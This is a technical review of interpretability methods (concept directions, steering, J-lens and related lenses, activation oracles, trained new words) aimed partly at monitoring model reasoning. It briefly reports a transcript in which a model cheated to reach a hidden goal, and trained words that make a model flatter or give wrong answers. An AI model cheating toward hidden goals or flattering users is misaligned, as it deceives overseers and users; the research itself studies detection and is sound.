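Scherbakov and colleagues next tested the directions on 128,000 exchanges between users and chatbots and 128,000 passages from the web, none of them written for the test. For each side of each pair, they ranked the texts by their strongest token readings and kept the top 128. They marked up to five places in each text where the reading was most extreme, then used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to check whether the marked passages expressed the concept. Overall, 49 to 54% of the top-ranked texts passed this check. All 1,036 pairs had at least one verified example in all three model families, and 1,025 to 1,030 had at least 16 from a single source.

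One example per pair is an easy standard to meet, and the acceptance rate is also hard to interpret because the judge accepted a text if just one marked passage clearly expressed the concept. If each text had five marked passages, each with an independent 13% chance of passing, the judge would accept about half of the texts (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Scherbakov and colleagues don't report how many random texts or texts picked by word counts would have passed.

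Picking the top 128 texts out of 128,000 also tests only the highest readings. It can show that these often belong to real examples, but not how many examples the direction misses or whether middling readings correspond to borderline cases, which matters most for a fuzzy concept.

Retrieval is an even weaker test of whether the direction tracks only typical words. The judge was told to accept a passage if its "wording or meaning" matched the concept, so an apology could pass as an example of admitting error because of its words alone. Detections did often fall near such words. "Admitting error" was detected at apologies, and "compassion" at the language of kindness. To rule out vocabulary, a researcher could rank the same texts by word counts and have people judge those that only the direction ranks highly.

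### Steering and typical words

To test steering, Scherbakov and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write 24 prompts for each of 1,035 pairs, on the pair's theme but favouring neither side. They added the direction while the model answered, at 10, 25 or 50% of a typical activation's length. The judge's ratings for the target concept, relevance and fluency each ran from 0 to 2, and the overall score is their harmonic mean. An answer with 1, 2 and 2 points gets

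3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5

and a zero on any criterion makes the overall score zero.

At the best layer and strength for each model, the average was 1.24 for Qwen3-8B, 1.27 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.18 for Gemma-2-9B, but results varied a good deal around these averages. At the highest strength, steering Qwen3-8B towards the antagonist side made 47% of its answers highly repetitive, compared with 17% for the concept side. In one example, Qwen3-8B was asked to argue that it was better than similar systems. It offered to clarify its limitations when steered towards honesty about limits, and called itself "the ultimate genius" when steered the other way.

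A direction that represents only vocabulary could produce some of these effects by making the model use typical words, and the judge might give credit for those words. To test this, Scherbakov and colleagues chose 20 pairs and counted how often Qwen3-8B used the 20 words most typical of the target side.

| Steering strength | Typical words as a share of output | Mean steering score |
|---|---|---|
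| None | 1.87% | not reported |
| 0.1 | 2.26% | 1.19 |
| 0.25 | 2.83% | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 3.99% | 1.35 |

At the highest strength, the share of typical words rose for all 20 pairs. But the increase had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the steering score, so the pairs whose typical words increased most didn't reliably have the highest scores. Doubling the strength from 0.25 to 0.5 also added many typical words but hardly improved the score. With only 20 pairs, though, the data are compatible with anything from no relation to a strong one. Successful steering should also add some typical words, because a text that expresses compassion will tend to use the language of compassion.

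Scherbakov and colleagues got poor results when they steered Qwen3-8B along 20 directions with prompts in the five languages of the stories, plus Korean and Arabic. At a nominal strength of 0.1, the answers averaged 0.24 to 0.30 out of 2 for expressing the concept. At 0.25 and above, only the direction for using the first person scored above zero, and its answers just repeated "I". At the highest strength, 75% of the tokens for Russian, Korean and Arabic prompts were in the wrong script.

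The steering strength probably caused the problem. In this experiment, the scale included the prompt's first token, which made it 10 to 16 times larger than in the main steering tests. A nominal strength of 0.1 therefore corresponds to 1.0 to 1.6 on the usual scale, two to three times the highest strength used elsewhere. The experiment shows that steering far too strongly ruins the output in any language. Steering across languages with these directions at ordinary strengths remains untested.

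### Directions that drive a task and directions that stay stable

A direction that successfully steers a model may still depend on the text's form. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that the ability to steer and independence from form can belong to different parts of a model. They tested four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt gave a few examples of a relation, such as antonyms (hot → cold) or cause and effect (rain → wet), then a new word for the model to pair in the same way. Each of the seven relations came in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions.

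They built two kinds of vector from the same prompts, each by adding up the outputs of a few attention heads, the parallel units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For a function vector, they chose the heads that most influenced the answer. They measured this influence by inserting a head's average output on intact prompts into scrambled ones and recording how much more likely the right answer became. For a concept vector, they chose the heads whose outputs were most similar across prompts about the same relation, regardless of format. In each of the four models, the top five heads for the two kinds of vector did not overlap.

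Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions, and their effects differed accordingly. In one test, the prompt given to Llama-3.1-70B mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with the word "salty", which the model tended to translate. Opiełka and colleagues added vectors for the antonym relation and recorded which tokens gained the most probability.

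| Format used to build the vector | With the function vector | With the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| Open questions in French | beginnings of French words, up 31 and 27 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple-choice questions | an opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

Concept vectors thus seem to represent the relation more abstractly but affect the model less. They had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so they seem to strengthen a relation that is already present rather than introduce it. Opiełka and colleagues also moved outputs between formats to check that their method hadn't simply favoured format-specific heads, and it again selected heads behind the function vectors and none behind the concept vectors. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language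 Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) found stable vectors for antonyms and categories in Llama 3.1, but not for the more abstract relations "previous" and "next".

All of these relations have ordinary names, and each task has a right answer. The vectors also come from selected attention heads, whereas a difference in means uses the whole activation, so the same split may not occur for directions extracted from stories. Scherbakov and colleagues found that their directions changed little with the prompt format, but the story itself stayed the same. A stricter test of a direction meant to detect hidden gaps would compare the direction from essays with one from, say, mathematical proofs or customer emails. A monitor has to work on all of these, and for monitoring, it matters more that the direction gives the same reading for the same fault than that it can steer the model.

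## Reading the direction out in words

When a researcher extracts a direction from a written description, translating the direction back into words helps check whether it captures what was described. If a direction meant for confident prose that hides gaps translates to "certain", "clearly" and "definitely", it probably tracks only the tone. A direction from a sparse autoencoder starts with no description, so a translation may give the first clue to its meaning. However, the tools that need the least compute translate into single tokens, which can only approximate a concept that takes a phrase to express.

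### How the J-lens works

An older tool, the logit lens, treats a middle-layer activation as if it came from the last layer and scores it against the vector the model stores for each token. This works fairly well in late layers but fails in earlier ones, which encode information differently. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to correct for this difference.

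The J-lens is based on what happens after a small change to the activation at layer ℓ and token position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the last layer's activations at that position and later ones. For small changes, a matrix called the Jacobian describes this effect. On a single text, though, the matrix mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with the particular use it makes of the concept there. To isolate the general tendency, the researchers averaged the matrix over token positions and 1,000 ordinary texts:

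J_ℓ = average of ∂h(last layer, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all texts and all t′ ≥ t

They then multiply an activation h by this matrix and treat the result like any last-layer activation:

scores = W · norm(J_ℓ h)

Here norm is the rescaling the model applies before predicting a token, and W has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the activation makes the model more likely to output, either immediately or later, on average across contexts.

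Suppose activations have two numbers, the rows for "fruit" and "stone" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the remaining layers on average swap the two numbers. If we leave out the rescaling, the logit lens gives the activation (1, 3) a score of 1 for "fruit" and 3 for "stone". The J-lens first turns the activation into (3, 1), so "fruit" gets 3 and "stone" gets 1. Multiplying a token's row by the transpose of J_ℓ gives that token's direction at layer ℓ, which is (0, 1) for "fruit". *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that, averaged over contexts, a small step along this direction raises the token's score more than an equal step in any other direction.

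The lens can reveal concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens reads "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changes the answer from 8 to 6. Swaps like this produced the expected new answer 70% of the time on 50 similar prompts, so the model evidently uses many of these directions in its reasoning.

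The J-lens can output only single tokens because each row of W corresponds to one token. It shows "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Extending the calculation to phrases is difficult because the probability of a phrase's second token depends on the model having already produced the first. Which words and phrases are single tokens also varies between models. Qwen's vocabulary, for example, has one Chinese token that means "what does this mean", so a lens can represent that idea in Qwen but not in a model without such a token.

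The researchers concede that even if the model represents each abstract concept as one direction, some of these directions may be combinations of many tokens, with each token contributing only a little. For example, a direction that is the equal sum of 400 perpendicular token directions has a cosine of 1/√400, or 0.05, with each of them. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the best match among 100,000 random directions has a cosine of about 0.07, so the top of the list could consist of tokens that match by chance. Even without this problem, some readings make no sense to the researchers, and they don't know why.

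### How much of a direction lies in J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so a sum of enough token directions can reproduce almost any activation. To define a readable activation precisely, the researchers limited the sum to a small number of token directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights, and called the set of all such sums J-space. They then took directions extracted without the lens and split each into its closest match in J-space and a remainder.

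The first set contained directions extracted from single words with the "Tell me about" request. The part in J-space had a median of 6 to 7% of the direction's variance, or squared length, so it was about a quarter as long as the whole direction. To compare the effects of this part and the remainder, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, swapped that item's concept for another, and checked whether the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. They rescaled all the changes to the same size.

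The second set represented unspoken intermediate steps, such as China in a question about a Chinese landmark. Each direction was the mean for prompts implying one intermediate concept minus the mean for prompts implying any of them. For this set, 10 to 15% of the variance lay in J-space. A trial succeeded if the model's top answer changed to match the new concept.

| What the researchers swapped | New concept in the top five answers | Answer to a two-step question changed as expected |
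|---|---|---|
| J-lens token directions | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the direction in J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |

The remainder's effect was also largely indirect. When the researchers held the relevant J-lens readings at their original values throughout the model, the remainder's success rate fell to zero in the first experiment and 6% in the second. The first result partly follows from the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says. The second is more informative because the answer in that experiment is a different word from the concept.

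A large remainder is therefore normal, even for concepts with simple names. Finding that 93% of the direction for "confident prose that covers gaps" lies outside J-space would be no evidence either way about whether the concept is wordless. A figure of 99% would suggest that tokens capture it unusually badly if named concepts extracted in the same way had 93%. Nobody has reported such a comparison for concepts that take a sentence to express.

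The remainder may also contain information that matters to a monitor. In another experiment, the researchers built directions for properties such as past tense and removed their J-space part. Past-tense sentences still moved the reading by about six standard deviations, although the token "past" ranked very low in the J-lens. The model also continued such passages in the correct tense. So the model can represent and use a property whose name the lens doesn't show.

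Most unreadable directions probably have mundane meanings. The lens gave a reading sharply concentrated on a few tokens for at most about 15% of directions from sparse autoencoders, excluding those that merely promote the next word. The others were mostly about syntax and bookkeeping. One responded to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, which no single English word describes. The lens gave unrelated tokens for it, while an automatic label based on example texts described it clearly. A direction can therefore represent a concept that has no word and still be irrelevant to monitoring the model's reasoning.

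### Templates and trained oracles for phrases

The same researchers developed two extensions to longer expressions. The first, the Template Lens, starts from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude writes short passages that end just before w would naturally appear, without using the word itself. If μ(w) is the average activation at the end of these passages, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of such activations over all words, the template for w is

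(Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ(w) − μ)

where λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. This is a difference in means, corrected for the ways in which activations usually vary. On the email that the J-lens read as "black", the Template Lens gave "blackmail". Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven also changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German.

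The Template Lens sometimes outputs the final answer instead of an intermediate step, and a few words rank near the top of its readings regardless of the text. It can also output only the words and phrases on its list. The public version for Qwen3.6-27B in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* has 13,731 entries, including "ice cream" and "what this means".

One could add a phrase such as "glosses over the gaps" to the list, but its template would come from passages in which the model is about to make that criticism, while a direction extracted from stories comes from texts that have the fault. The template and the direction may differ, since a model can respond to a fault without being about to mention it.

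The second extension, the Oracle Lens, removes the fixed list. The researchers trained one model to convert any phrase into a template, then froze it and trained a second model to propose phrases. They rewarded the second model when a weighted sum of its phrases' templates came close to the original activation. In a test on faulty code, the phrases included "delete keys while iterating", a programming error with no one-word name. On average, the phrases accounted for 31% of the variance in the activations, after a correction for the activations' usual spread. At most positions the phrases were predictions of upcoming text, but at full stops, line breaks and similar points they were often comments on the situation. A researcher looking for a judgement about a passage should therefore start with the activations at those points.

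### Concept Lens and the "black hole" example

Gong and colleagues estimate that preparing the Oracle Lens for a single layer takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor. A Template Lens takes 20 to 30 hours, plus $1,500 to $2,000 for writing the passages. Their own method, Concept Lens, takes 0.1 hours to set up for Qwen3.6-27B if a token lens already exists, because it relies mostly on the model under study.

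In the main Concept Lens example, Llama-3.1-8B completes a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unspoken intermediate step is "black hole". At layer 24, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth. Concept Lens treats this and other highly ranked tokens as possible first tokens of a phrase. For "black", it prompts the model with the original sentence, a statement that the sentence will bring a concept to mind, and "black" as the start of the phrase for that concept. The model's likely continuations, including "black hole", become candidate phrases.

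The scoring step requires a direction for each candidate. Concept Lens asks the model to remember the concept "black hole" and follows this with the unrelated statement "The capital of France is Paris". Traces of the concept remain in the activations at these later tokens. If h(t) is the activation at token t of the statement and μ(t) is the usual activation there, the candidate's direction is

v = Σ α(t) (h(t) − μ(t))

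with positive weights α(t) that add up to 1. After converting v to the layer under study, the method ranks candidates by the cosine between norm(Jv) and norm(Jh), where h is now the original activation. It scores ordinary tokens on the same scale, and "black hole" comes first. How likely the model was to propose a phrase has no influence on its score.

Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 sentences in each of five models. They used the J-lens and the R-lens, a variant that changes how the Jacobian is computed and gives clearer readings in early layers. The percentages below are averages over the five models.

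| Method | Target among the candidates | Target in the top ten | Target in the top ten when supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |
| Template Lens | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |

Concept Lens ranked a supplied target in the top ten 80 to 99% of the time, depending on the model. Dividing the second column by the first gives 84% for the J-lens version, 88% for the R-lens version and 84% for the Template Lens. The methods were therefore about equally good at ranking targets that were among their candidates, and nearly all the difference between them came from how often their candidates included the target.

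This is a serious limitation for concepts that have no established word or phrase. The targets in the test were mostly established phrases, and the models completed them correctly 89.9% of the time when given the sentence and the right first token. The concept of confident prose that covers gaps has no established phrase, so it has no right first token. Possible descriptions include "overconfident argument", "hand-waving" and "skipped steps", which start with different words and mean slightly different things. The method can only rank descriptions that a person or a model has proposed.

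Some examples come closer to a concept that no single word expresses. Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer, "Noor is the youngest", to a consistent puzzle and a contradictory one. Concept Lens ranked "contradiction between the statements" highly for the contradictory puzzle but favoured "youngest person" for the consistent one. In another pair, "humour or irony" ranked 3rd for a sarcastic remark and 4,930th for the same words used sincerely. These are selected illustrations, but they suggest the scoring can work for descriptive phrases.

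A researcher who already has a description can skip the proposal step. They could score "confident prose that hides gaps" against the direction, along with near misses such as "confident prose without gaps" and "hesitant prose with gaps". If the near misses scored just as well, the direction would probably represent something broader than intended. Gong and colleagues tested activations from particular sentences, so a researcher would first have to check that the scoring also works for directions averaged over many stories.

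### Describing a concept with a set of tokens

Several tokens together can describe a concept that no single one of them expresses. The simplest way to choose them is to take the top of the J-lens list, but this often contains near-synonyms. For example, if a direction is (2, 0, 1) and the token directions are (1, 0, 0) for "confident", (0.8, 0.6, 0) for "certain" and (0, 0, 1) for "gap", the dot products are 2, 1.6 and 1, so "confident" and "certain" lead the list. If we instead choose "confident" first and subtract its contribution, (0, 0, 1) is left. The dot product of this remainder is 1 with "gap" and 0 with "certain", so we choose "gap" next.

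Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, used this greedy procedure on models that process images as well as text. At each step they added the token that best matched the part of the activation not yet accounted for, then recalculated all the weights. For a picture of a bicycle, the first 15 tokens included "bicycle", "bike" and "road". Larger sets added "riders", "handle", "gravel" and "fork". For a Canadian flag, "maple" was only 116th in the ordinary ranking but had one of the five largest weights in the greedy set. The greedy sets reproduced the activations much better than sets of alternative names for the concept did, although the names covered more of the top ten tokens. The highest-ranked words are not always the best description of an activation.

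There is also evidence that models represent a broad category through its members. When Claude read a list of animals, the J-lens soon showed many animal words, including ones that had not yet appeared in the list. A category without a name, such as things to save from a fire, might also show up as a group of related words that a reader must interpret.

But a set of tokens doesn't specify how they are related. "Confident", "gap" and "argument" could describe either an argument that confidently hides its gaps or a confident argument about the gap between rich and poor. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that its lens treats an activation as a flat collection of concepts, though the model may well combine them in a more structured way. This limitation matters most for concepts that take a phrase to express, because much of a phrase's meaning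 comes from how its words fit together.

### Free-text descriptions and their errors

Methods that produce whole sentences can express these relations. Patchscopes and a similar method, SelfIE, insert an activation into a prompt and have a language model describe it. They need little preparation, but Gong and colleagues cite evidence that familiar word associations can override the information in the activation. The description may then be fluent and plausible but mainly reflect those associations.

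Researchers can also train a model for this task. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer any question about an activation, with training tasks that include answering classification questions and predicting the surrounding text. The trained models can sometimes report information that does not appear in the context. A researcher could ask such an oracle whether a passage hides gaps in its reasoning. But an oracle that has learned to recover the surrounding text might reconstruct the argument and evaluate it independently, in which case a correct answer would not show that the original model had detected the gap. The oracle may also be less reliable on a concept direction, because it was trained on ordinary activations and a concept direction is an average difference between many texts.

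Natural-language autoencoders use one model to turn an activation into a written explanation and a second model to turn the explanation back into an activation (*From Correlation to Cause*, 2026). They don't require questions with known answers. The two models first learn from descriptions written by a teacher model, then train together to make the rebuilt activation match the original (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026). The explanations are readable and informative, but they include false claims about the text the original model was processing. *From Correlation to Cause* notes that the rate of such claims doesn't fall with further training.

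Training the two models together makes such errors more likely to persist. Suppose the first model writes "a letter from a bank" for any formal text, and the second learns to turn this phrase into the activation for formality. The rebuilt activation will be accurate even when the text has nothing to do with banks. Such mismatches between phrase and meaning could be especially common for concepts that have no established phrase, though nobody seems to have tested this. The Oracle Lens may be less prone to them because its phrase-to-template model stays fixed, but it reproduces activations much less completely.

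In a comparison in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, sentences were sometimes more informative than single words. An automated investigator assessed 18 claims about a model's thinking in six transcripts, using either words from the J-lens or sentences from natural-language autoencoders. It did about equally well with both on four transcripts, but on one about cheating it scored 4.5 out of 10 with the J-lens and 10 with the autoencoders. One claim there was about whether the model registered that its answer had achieved a hidden goal. The J-lens gave "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the investigator considered suggestive but inconclusive. However, the comparison favours the autoencoders because the correct answers came from a study that had used them.

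Feldhus and Kopf describe similar problems with written labels for neurons and sparse-autoencoder directions. The labels are often too broad, and they change with the prompt and the model that writes them. A common check is to give a second model the label and a new text, then have it predict how strongly the neuron will respond. In an early study that labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 labels (0.3%) scored at least 0.8 out of 1. This test is much stricter than judging whether a label sounds reasonable, although a good score may partly reflect the second model's skill at guessing.

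### When a direction remains unreadable

If a direction's top tokens make no sense, a researcher should first rule out noise by checking that two halves of the stories give similar directions. If the directions are similar but their top tokens differ, the tokens are probably accidental matches. The lens can also be noisy, especially in the first third of the layers. A researcher can check for this by recomputing the lens from other texts, which is practical because the J-lens outperformed older lenses even when computed from as few as ten texts.

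A tool may fail to describe a stable direction because of the tool's own limitations. To test this, the researcher can extract directions in the same way for concepts with known descriptions, including some that take a whole sentence, and check whether the tool recovers them. If it fails on these too, its failure on the new direction means little. The researcher can then supply a description instead of relying on the tool to propose one. In the tests of Concept Lens with the J-lens, supplying the target reduced the failure rate from 63% to 11%.

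The evidence that a direction represents a concept without a name is strongest when a full description captures the concept but single tokens and set phrases don't. A researcher could write a one-sentence description based on texts with high, middling and low readings, then ask people or another model to use it to rank new texts. Their rankings should match the direction's readings better than rankings based on word counts or descriptions of neighbouring concepts. If no description works, the direction might represent something that people don't yet understand. But it might also be a mixture of unrelated features or a signal that helps organise the model's computation, and researchers can't tell which from an unreadable list of tokens.

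## Giving the concept a word of its own

When a concept takes a full sentence to describe, people sometimes invent a word for it, such as "doomscrolling". Researchers can do something similar in a language model by adding a token to its vocabulary and training that token to stand for the concept. They can then use the token in prompts and ask the model what it means, which is another way to check what the model has learned.

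### The argument for new vocabulary

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people can't understand AI systems without new words, because people and machines divide the world into different concepts. They assume, without trying to prove it, that some concepts belong only to people and some only to machines, and that even those that seem shared probably differ on close inspection. An unfamiliar label, unlike the name "sentiment neuron", would remind researchers that they still have to find out what it means.

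A good new word, in their view, is neither too specific nor too general to be useful. People would rarely need a word for the exact placement of the chairs around one person's table, while "thing" covers so much that it conveys almost nothing. People should also be able to reuse the word in many contexts and combine it with others, as they do with "house" in "houseboat" and "courthouse". The concept should be within reach of those who have to learn it. This criterion, which they call proximity, comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's work on what learners can do with help but not alone. A word for confident prose that covers gaps in the reasoning would do well by all these criteria, since it would apply to essays, proofs and business plans, and most readers could learn it from a few examples.

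The paper also responds to the opposing view that existing words are enough if people combine them into longer descriptions. It objects that these would be cumbersome, which is a good reason to want a word for a concept that comes up often. But the objection doesn't show that a description leaves anything out, and someone testing a single direction may need only the description.

Others expect the differences to disappear as models grow, since larger models already share many more human concepts than earlier ones did. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the opposite from systems that surpass people, and note that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can still change a model's response drastically. Neither side bases its argument on a measurement of how the differences have changed over time. Some researchers want a complete map of a model's features and circuits, or an exact account of its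 mechanisms without abstraction. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that a complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to understand the worm, and that no level of detail, from layers down to atoms, is obviously the right one.

New labels carry their own risk because people tend to treat anything with a name as a single thing. A researcher could train a word on a mixture of two unrelated faults, and it would look just like a word for one concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it.

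### Training a new word

A model stores a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, which enters the first layer when the token appears in a text. In neologism learning, researchers add a token for a new word and train only its embedding, keeping the rest of the model frozen. The model therefore behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent. The model's input doesn't include the word's spelling, so the model has to learn the word's meaning from the training examples.

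Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues built these examples from LIMA, a collection of varied questions. To each question they added a sentence such as "Give me a ~flattery answer", where "~flattery" is the new token. They paired each prompt with a chosen response, written by a stronger model instructed to flatter the user, and a rejected response, which showed the model's default behaviour. Three samples for each of 700 questions gave them 2,100 examples per concept. The new token's embedding started as a copy of the embedding for a neutral word, either "accurate" or "single".

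Training adjusts the embedding to make the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less so. Let r(y) be the increase in the log-probability of a response y since training began. The loss for each example is then

L = −log σ(β[r(chosen) − r(rejected)]) − log σ(β r(chosen))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a setting. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, used β = 0.2. At the start both increases are 0 and the loss is 1.39. If the chosen response gains 10 and the rejected one loses 10, the loss falls to 0.15. If the chosen response loses 5 and the rejected one loses 25, the difference between them is the same, but the loss is still 1.33. The second term thus prevents the word from succeeding merely by making the rejected response less likely.

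The rejected responses serve much the same purpose as the contrasting examples in a difference in means. Training a word for confident prose that hides gaps would therefore require rejected responses that are equally confident but sound.

### How a new word differs from a direction

A new word changes the model's input at one position. Like any other word, it affects later tokens only through the model's attention to that position. Steering changes the activations at a chosen layer, and *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) explains that it can keep changing them directly at every token the model generates.

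Other words in a sentence can modify a new word. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry trained a word for answers suited to schoolchildren and asked for answers that were "~kidmode", "not ~kidmode" and "anti-~kidmode". In their example, the explanations became steadily more technical in that order. This is encouraging for fuzzy concepts, though one example can't show that the model distinguishes degrees of a concept as people would.

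However, a new word's embedding can't be used to measure how strongly a text shows a concept. The embedding belongs to the input layer, so projecting a middle-layer activation onto it would mean little. To get a direction from the word, a researcher could have the model answer the same questions with and without it, then subtract the average activation without the word from the average with it. If this direction were close to one extracted from stories, two quite different methods would have produced similar results.

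### What new words can control

Hewitt and colleagues tested their words on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, using 100 new questions. They measured how much of the difference between default answers and training answers each word reproduced:

share = (score with the word − default score) / (training score − default score)

For short answers, the default averaged 787 words and the training answers 90. The new word brought the average down to about 55 words, which is 105% of the way from the default to the training answers. The words for single-sentence answers, flattery, refusals, wrong answers and frequent use of "like" reached 95 to 103%. Only the word for long answers did poorly, at 36%.

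They then tried five concepts from AxBench, which scores answers from 0 to 2. Prompts using the new words scored 1.54 to 1.91, prompts describing the concept in English scored 1.72 to 1.92, and prompts that didn't mention it scored at most 0.4. Hewitt and colleagues present these concepts as more complex, but the five include references to islands, references to payments and forms of the word "write". A model can satisfy most of them by using the right vocabulary, so they are quite unlike a concept such as hidden gaps in reasoning.

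When a concept has a workable description, a new word is mainly a convenience, because a plain instruction often works just as well. On Mistral 7B, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry's word for short answers had a share of 95.5%, compared with 94.8% for the instruction used to produce the training data. For answers suited to children, the instruction did better, with a share of 85.7% compared with 69.2% for the word. In stronger models, examples can also replace the word. Across five concepts, new words in Gemma had a share of 101%. Putting ten examples in the prompt instead gave 46% in Gemma and 96% in Gemini-2.5-Flash.

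Concepts that are hard to describe are a more interesting test. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for "likely" answers, meaning answers that a stronger model, Gemini, considers more probable than a reference answer. People can define this concept precisely but may have no idea what such answers look like. They trained the word together with words for short answers and for answers containing more numbers, and compared all three with prompts containing five examples. They scored combinations by the harmonic mean of the success rates for the requested properties.

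| Requested answer | Five examples | New words |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Numerical | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Likely | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Short and numerical | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Short and likely | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Numerical and likely | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| All three | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The large gain for "likely" is less impressive because short answers also tend to be likely. Asking only for a short answer with the new word produced a likely one 72% of the time, compared with 67% when asking for a likely answer. The best evidence that the word for "likely" means more than "short" comes from requests for numerical answers. Adding "likely" to these requests raised the rate of likely answers from 10% to 24%, while only 4 to 5% of the answers were short with or without it.

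Combining words that researchers trained separately is harder. When Park, Ramamurthi and Terry asked for an answer that was both short and suited to children, the share of answers suited to children fell from 69% to 23%. Hewitt and colleagues found that prompts with two new words had an average success rate of 52% after training on a single phrasing of the request, and 76% after longer training on more varied phrasings. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) instead trains an additional token for combining behaviours, which also works with behaviours absent from its training.

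### Asking the model what its word means

Hewitt and colleagues also asked Gemma to define its new words, which they call self-verbalization. The training examples contained no definitions, so Gemma could define a word correctly only by describing what it had learned from the examples. Its definitions could also be fluent but wrong, like free-text readouts of activations. The researchers checked them with plug-in evaluation, in which they replaced the new word in the prompt with Gemma's definition and measured the same share as before.

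They tested single-word synonyms and longer descriptions. To write each description, they asked twelve questions about the word and had Gemini-2.5-Flash condense the answers into one instruction.

| Trained to produce | Starting word | Some of the synonyms | Share, best synonym | Share, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | accurate | detailed, lengthy | 24% | 39% |
| Short answers | accurate | exact, precise, accurate | 58% | 110% |
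| Single sentences | accurate | statement, declaration | 86% | 98% |
| Frequent "like" | single | solitary, lone, isolated | 5% | 32% |
| Flattery | single | unmatched, unrivaled | 33% | 100% |
| Refusals | single | ineffective, nonfunctional | 44% | 76% |
| Wrong answers | single | small, tiny, little | 24% | 127% |

The descriptions averaged 83%, not far below the 92% for the new words themselves. The synonyms did much worse, and some of them seem to come from the starting word. The word for overusing "like" started from "single", and its synonyms include "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", which have nothing to do with overusing "like". The synonyms for the word that shortens answers include its starting word, "accurate". Training each word again from a different starting point would show which synonyms depend on the examples.

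High scores for descriptions can be misleading too. The training data for wrong answers came from a request for factually wrong or fatally flawed answers, but the description recommends, among other things, replying with a random word or string of characters. Such replies are certainly wrong, which helps explain the score of 127%, but readers of the description would not guess what the training answers looked like. Plug-in evaluation tests only the property that researchers choose to score, so for confident prose that covers gaps, they should rate confidence and gaps separately and check that the answers are still coherent arguments.

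It is also unclear how much of a description comes from the model's own account. The questions included a request for an answer of the trained kind, so Gemma often displayed the behaviour while describing it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini based part of its description on how often Gemma wrote "like". Such a description may still be useful, but an outside reader could have written it from examples. In Park, Ramamurthi and Terry's experiments, the model invented words, such as "poornessily", which it explained as making things simple and easy to understand. The researchers suspect that these were failed attempts to write "~kidmode", since the model had never been shown the new word in a response.

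*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about this research, says that nobody knows when self-verbalization works, and that it may work less well for concepts that depend less on particular words. Those would include most concepts that take a sentence to express.

### The case of "lack"

Hewitt and colleagues' best-known example came from an early experiment with a word for single-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for synonyms, its response described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and included "lack" in the list. They took this for a failure, but when they asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. One such request, for a tiramisu recipe, produced little more than a few ingredients and the instruction "Repeat".

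Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because they saw no link between the word and short answers. Asking for "a record answer" left the length unchanged at 42.8 sentences, so the shortening isn't simply a reaction to an odd request. It also occurs outside Gemma. "Lack" reduced the median length of Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4. Models may be confusing "lack" with "laconic". Hewitt and colleagues note that the two words share no subword tokens, but according to a summary of their paper's conference version, GPT-5 sometimes mentioned "laconic" when asked for a lack answer, so some models may treat "lack" as a misspelling.

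Anyone judging the synonym by how sensible it sounded would have rejected it. Sensible-sounding synonyms can also fail. "Detailed" seems like a good synonym for a word that lengthens answers, yet asking Gemma for a detailed answer made its answers slightly shorter. The blog post adds that "lack" captured the terse tone of the training answers better than "single-sentence" did. A description therefore needs to be tested on both the model and people.

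Hewitt and colleagues did not run the second test on "lack". They relied on their own sense that the word has little to do with brevity, but people asked for "a lack answer" might well give a short one too. A small survey could settle whether "lack" is a machine-only synonym.

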